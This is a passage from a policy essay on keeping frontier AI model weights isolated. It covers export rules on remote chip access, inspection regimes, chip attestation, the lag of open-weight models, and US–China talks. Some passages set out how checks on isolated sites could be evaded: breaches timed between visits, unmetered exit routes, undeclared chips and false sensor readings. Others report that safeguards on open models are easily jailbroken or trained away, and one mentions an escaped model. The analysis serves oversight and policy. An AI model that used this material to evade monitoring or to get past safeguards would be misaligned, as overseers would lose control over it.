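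A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent one in another country. The new rule narrows that exception.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles), or roughly 760 H100 chips. Data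 centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Operators that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centers to do "robust due diligence on their customers", including on indirect owners. Providers must therefore establish who a customer is, who controls it and how much computing power it gets, but they don't have to identify models.

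The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or posts, comes closest to the sort of classification Heim and colleagues had in mind. The exemption applies only if someone establishes that a customer is using its chips to make recommendations and not to train a chatbot. Experience with the exemption should show whether providers can do this reliably or simply take customers' word for it.

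An isolation rule would need a far lower threshold, because a customer with 760 H100s could run 47 copies of the trillion-parameter model at once. The November rule also applies to certain foreign customers, while most of the models an American regulator would want to isolate belong to American companies. It formally removes the export category for model weights that the Diffusion rule created. For now, the Commerce Department is adding checks on computing power while giving up its only control on the weights themselves.

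### A regulator with inspectors

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They concluded that a system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify compliance and punish violations. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security. They then compared four approaches for AI.

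| Approach | Who runs it | Main checks | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Inspections, audits, and simulated attacks by government testers | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Third-party audits and regular scans for flaws | Medium | Medium | Medium |
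| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Third-party audits and regular scans for flaws | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No common system | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. The researchers recommend no single approach, and argue that the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous AI is likely to be and whether market pressure is enough. Strict government standards may be justified if AI could cause a catastrophe, but a lighter system may be enough for more modest dangers.

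For an isolation rule, that reasoning favors mandatory standards, because nobody would order a company to move a valuable model to an air-gapped system unless they thought the danger was extreme. Mandatory standards are also the only one of the four options that can bind a developer willing to do without government customers or an industry certificate. The main argument against them is their cost, which Mitch and colleagues warn could hold back innovation and make it harder for small companies to compete. A rule that covered only a few of the most capable models would limit these effects, since small companies rarely have such models.

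The regulator would need new legal powers. Heim and colleagues examined two laws the US government already uses. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base, but does not provide for continuous monitoring or clear checks on compliance. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is stronger, but it covers dealings with foreigners and requires the president to keep declaring a national emergency. Neither law clearly authorizes inspectors to enter an American company's data center and count copies of a model.

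The number of inspectors needed might be less of a problem than the skills they would need. Suppose the country had ten isolated facilities, and a team of six spent two weeks at each one four times a year. That would take 480 person-weeks a year, or about 11 full-time inspectors if each spent 44 weeks a year on site. Even with several times as many people to write rules and study reports, the agency would be small. But its inspectors would have to understand AI chips, networks and secure buildings, and pass vetting as strict as the vetting for the staff they inspect. AI companies want the same people and can pay them far more.

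A regulator still needs to know where to send its inspectors. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry in which companies report each sale or transfer of advanced chips. Inspectors could then compare the chips a developer had bought with those they found, and ask about any that were missing. A registry would help more against someone running a hidden copy of a model at scale in a secret data center than against someone merely storing a copy on a disk.

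### Chips that report on themselves

If chips could provide proof of what they had run, known as attestation, a regulator would have to trust the developer and the cloud provider less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) discusses several proposals for this, including one in which a chip would limit how much computing it did for any program that lacked proof of approval. An owner who refused to identify a program would get little work out of the chip, so attestation would be hard to avoid.

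Attestation can work without a network, but it takes more effort. Normally, a checker sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with a fingerprint of its software, which shows that the reply is not a recording. At an isolated site, an inspector could carry the random number in on a disk. That would prove only what the chip was running during the visit, so the chip could keep a log between visits. Each entry would contain a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody could alter an old entry without breaking the chain. A counter that can only go up would stop the developer from cutting off the end of the log.

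Even perfect logs would cover only the chips that produced them. They also wouldn't show whether the building was isolated, because a chip can identify its software but can't detect a cable running from a nearby machine to the outside. Gomes also mentions chips that check their own location. The usual proposal is to time signals between the chip and computers in known places, but an air gap removes the connection this requires.

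Most chips now in use could not support such a scheme. Heim and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 and recent data center processors from AMD and Intel can attest to the software running in a protected environment. Manufacturers added this feature to reassure customers who don't trust a cloud provider. A regulator, however, has to deal with an owner who may want to hide something. That owner can leave the feature off, so a limit the owner can't remove has to be part of the chip's design.

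Gomes counts older hardware among the main difficulties of the transition, and it could be a lasting one for isolation. Even if manufacturers added such limits to every new chip, a hidden copy of the trillion-parameter model could run on only 16 old ones. Attestation therefore helps developers prove compliance more than it helps regulators detect breaches.

### Inspecting a site that nobody can watch remotely

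A regulator could monitor a model on a connected server from its own office if the operator sent logs and alarms as they occurred. An air gap blocks the regulator's remote access as well as a thief's. The regulator then has to rely on visits, on records that the developer can't change, or on a very narrow exception to the isolation.

| Check | What it could show | How a breach could escape it |
|---|---|---|
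| Visits by inspectors | Whether cables, doors and staff match the approved plan | It happens between visits |
| Sealed meters and logs | How much data has left since the last visit | The data leaves by a route without a meter |
| Attestation by chips | What the declared chips have run | The developer uses undeclared chips |
| A slow one-way status feed | Alarms and broken seals, almost at once | Someone gives the sensors false readings |

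Inspectors would rarely catch a breach as it happened. Twelve eight-hour visits a year cover about 1 percent of the time, and a hidden connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer the weights out in 13 minutes. Inspectors would therefore have to look for traces of earlier breaches. They could put numbered seals on unused network ports, compare the cabling with photographs from the previous visit, and check deliveries against the equipment list.

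A sealed meter on the approved exit would help to set the timetable for inspections. The 1-megabit-per-second link described earlier can carry about 324 gigabytes in 30 days, roughly a third of the weights in the example. Inspectors who read the meter every month could discover unusually heavy traffic well before a whole copy had left, and a thief who sent data slowly enough to escape notice would need decades to copy the weights.

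The status feed is worth considering even though a strict definition of an air gap would rule it out. At 10 kilobits a second, it could report every opened door and broken seal, but copying the weights through it would take about 25 years. Encryption keys could still leak, because they are small enough to be sent almost instantly. The feed should therefore come from the alarm system, on equipment with no connection to the machines that hold the weights or their keys.

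Inspection also creates security risks. A foreign agency that recruited one inspector might learn the layout and weak points of every facility in the country, while an employee could usually betray only one facility. An inspector's laptop could also bring in malicious software or be used to take secrets out. To reduce these risks, the regulator could keep a set of equipment permanently at each site and apply the two-person rule to its own staff.

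The response to a breach would depend on whether the model's weights might have been stolen. If inspectors found an unapproved cable but no sign that data had left, they could reasonably follow Mitch and colleagues' list of penalties, which starts with a plan to correct the fault and moves through rising penalties to a suspension of operations. If the weights might have gone, a fine would do nothing to contain the damage. The government would have to assume that someone else had the model and warn those it could be used against, so developers must have good reason to report a suspected theft immediately. It would help if the law punished concealment much more heavily than the breach itself.

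Gomes suggests that governing AI will probably require international institutions with a role similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a careful inventory can reveal missing plutonium but not copied model weights. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors could find every declared copy in place the day after a theft. They would learn more from records of what left the facility than from checking the stored copies.

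## Can the rule hold when weights are public or data centers are abroad?

Regulators enforce an isolation rule by giving orders to whoever holds the weights. For a closed model, that means one developer and a few cloud providers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and regulators have no list of people to contact.

The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with 320 billion parameters, under a license that lets anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a single server with eight H100 chips could run the model. A government could make websites under its control delete their copies and forbid cloud providers to host the model. That would hinder large-scale use, but it wouldn't remove copies from private machines.

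Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the measures that a guarded cloud service relies on. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested.

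A rule can therefore restrict open weights only before they are published. The clause proposed earlier would do this for American developers, who can't publish a model and also keep every copy off public networks, but it would not bind Z.ai.

### How long closed models stay ahead

Closed models currently lead open-weight ones by months. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability to when the open model's weights came out. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

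The lag in cyber ability was longer in the most recent measurement. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that result to October 16 and gives an average lag of four months in general ability, measured in May. CAISI, the US government's testing office, compared the previous model, GLM-5.2, with closed models released four to six months before it.

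| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | General | About 6 months |
| Raschka | December | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI | July | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber than in general ability. The latest figures show the reverse, so which lag is longer can change. One likely reason is that closed models improve in jumps. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat them.

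The short estimates may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, much more easily than for one they have never seen.

### What the delay could be used for

If OpenAI had isolated Astra on August 6, when it first suspected that the model was Critical, instead of releasing it on September 3, it would have kept cyber ability at that level from the public for about seven to eight months. This assumes that an open-weight model would match Astra's cyber ability six to seven months after the release date, in March or April 2027. With the three-month general lag, the delay would be only about four months.

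The 90 days' notice suggested earlier for customers of an isolated model would use up nearly all of a 93-day lead. If a developer started building a full SL5 facility only after a model crossed the threshold, an open-weight model would catch up long before the facility was finished. When the lead is this short, a rule meant to prevent misuse makes sense only if the facility already exists and the regulator acts before release.

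Defenders have already made good use of one such delay. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted organizations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities to build complete attacks without human help. Ten thousand flaws is a lot to find before attackers have similar tools, so *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June by the newsletter Risky Business, seems to go too far in arguing that progress in open models settled the dispute over restricting closed ones. But Anthropic gave defenders this head start by choosing its users, and an air gap would have slowed their work.

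The months of delay have to cover finding flaws, writing fixes, distributing them and getting people to install them. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before they send it out as an update, and the published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year might not install any fixes during the delay.

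All of this assumes, perhaps wrongly, that isolating closed models would not change how fast other models improve. Some open-weight developers appear to train on the answers of leading American models. If they depend heavily on this distillation, isolation would cut off their access to those answers and lengthen the delay. A White House memorandum from April 2026 said that models made this way do not match the originals' full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this is no longer consistently true, and gives the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

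Isolation could also speed up the followers. Customers who lost access to the best closed model might pay an open-weight developer instead, and the developer could spend that money on chips. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger, so the measured lag is a reasonable starting point but not a forecast.

A state that steals a leading model gains only a few months over waiting for a public equivalent, which makes it harder to justify spending tens of billions of dollars on a facility to prevent theft. The exception is a model that can automate AI research, because a thief could use those months to build a better one. Public models' lag behind leading models would grow if open-weight developers stopped publishing their best work. A sensible rule would let a model out of isolation once a public model could do the same things, unless the isolated model was prone to attacking other systems.

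### Why the White House left open models out

The voluntary testing framework that the White House finalized in August 2026 does not cover open-weight models, three people familiar with it told POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, so we can't check their account against the official text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). An exempt model might still face review later if its abilities jumped, according to a report from China's state news agency (新华网, 2026, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*).

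Some of the reasoning appears in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), the Chinese news site 观察者网's partisan retelling of a Bloomberg report. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the government wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of completing its procedures. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other companies and organizations had signed a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models too early. Anthropic's Amodei, by contrast, had called for mandatory government review of both open and closed models. Both sides were also defending their businesses, since Anthropic sells closed models and many of the signatories profit when open ones spread.

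Some good arguments for open models don't depend on anyone's profits. AISI notes that organizations can run them privately, adapt them, and rely on a version that no supplier can withdraw. The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that Z.ai argued small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Testing only American open models would also do little about the Chinese ones that lead the field.

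Still, open models need testing before release more than closed models do, so leaving them out is a mistake. A developer can restrict a closed model later if a test misses something, but only a test before publication can prevent harm from an open one. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, about three weeks after Z.ai had released the weights, so it could warn defenders but could not keep anyone from getting the model.

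Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Security partners tested the model during that time, and the company then published the weights anyway. Two weeks is enough to find some weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but much too short to repair the software the model could attack.

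### Whose order binds a model abroad

A closed model can also be hard to control if its weights are in another country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. An isolated facility abroad also depends on its host country. Local companies supply its electricity and cables, local authorities approve the building, and local police or soldiers would have to respond to an armed break-in. The host's intelligence service is therefore well placed to get at the weights, so the developer would have to trust the host government almost as much as its own staff.

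Developers have little reason to take that risk with the most capable models. They build abroad to get electricity, land, investment or a site that satisfies local data laws, and they can use such sites for weaker models. Distance is not much of an obstacle for a connected model either, since a signal in optical fiber can travel 10,000 kilometers and back in about a tenth of a second, a delay that a user would hardly notice in a written answer.

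An American order would probably still bind a developer that kept a covered model abroad. The best evidence is the Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, which required Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

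The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes the department's letter, which ended the need for a license for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". A reexport goes from one foreign country to another and an in-country transfer stays within one, so these terms reach well beyond the American border. The order restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to run them on different hardware.

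The host country's law would also apply. Its courts could order the local operator to preserve a server that the US government wanted erased, and the company might be unable to obey both governments. The developer could disable stored copies by destroying an encryption key held in the United States, but that wouldn't help if the host country seized a machine while the model was running.

### Would business move away?

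A strict national rule could push customers toward foreign models or push developers to leave, and there is much better evidence for the first effect. In June 2026, cheap Chinese models were quickly gaining customers in the United States, and GLM-5.2 was among the ten most used of the more than 400 models on OpenRouter, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic's two best models were switched off for part of that month, but price alone could explain the trend. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with China's DeepSeek V4-Pro.

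Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive people to places where nobody can watch them. Gomes's examples include a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before the US Justice Department broke it up, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organization had banned. These cases show that people evade controls on chips and chatbots, but they are weaker evidence about an isolation rule, which would affect only a few models and leave customers many legal alternatives.

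Developers would find it harder to leave. An order like the one in June applies to an American company wherever it puts its servers, so the company would have to do more than change its address to escape it. It would also need staff willing to move and tens of thousands of advanced chips, whose export the United States controls. A developer is more likely to lobby for an exemption or keep its models just below the threshold.

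### What an international rule would need

The 84-day difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo gives a rough idea of how much Chinese cooperation would lengthen the general lag. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights and American developers carried on as before, the lag would grow from about three months to about six. If developers in both countries stopped, the lag would depend on developers elsewhere.

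A promise not to publish dangerous weights would be the easiest part of an agreement to verify, because any breach would be public. Both governments would still have to agree on how dangerous is too dangerous to publish, and run comparable tests before release. Neither could undo a breach, so the agreement would also need a fast way to warn the makers of vulnerable software.

Verifying isolation would be much harder. Each country would have to declare its sites and let the other check them, but the sites are isolated largely to keep out the other country's intelligence service. Inspectors could perhaps carry out agreed checks without going near the machines that hold the weights. They could read sealed meters on the outgoing links, count chips and inspect cables, using equipment both countries had examined beforehand. Even so, a successful inspection would show only that the declared site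 was isolated. A hidden copy could run elsewhere on a handful of chips, so a treaty could realistically limit large-scale use but not stop every copy.

Other countries would want something in return for accepting a ban on publishing the strongest models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chips AI needs. For much of the world, downloading an open-weight model is the most practical way to have AI that no foreign company controls. Affordable access through a supervised service would make the ban easier for these countries to accept.

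The United States and China have not come close to such an agreement. In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit that month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

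US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This was the most specific commitment, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included it. Neither the written nor the spoken accounts in these reports cover where models may run, whether developers may publish weights, or whether the two governments may inspect each other's sites. The incident channel could still be useful, because a government that learned of a stolen or escaped model would need a quick way to tell the other.
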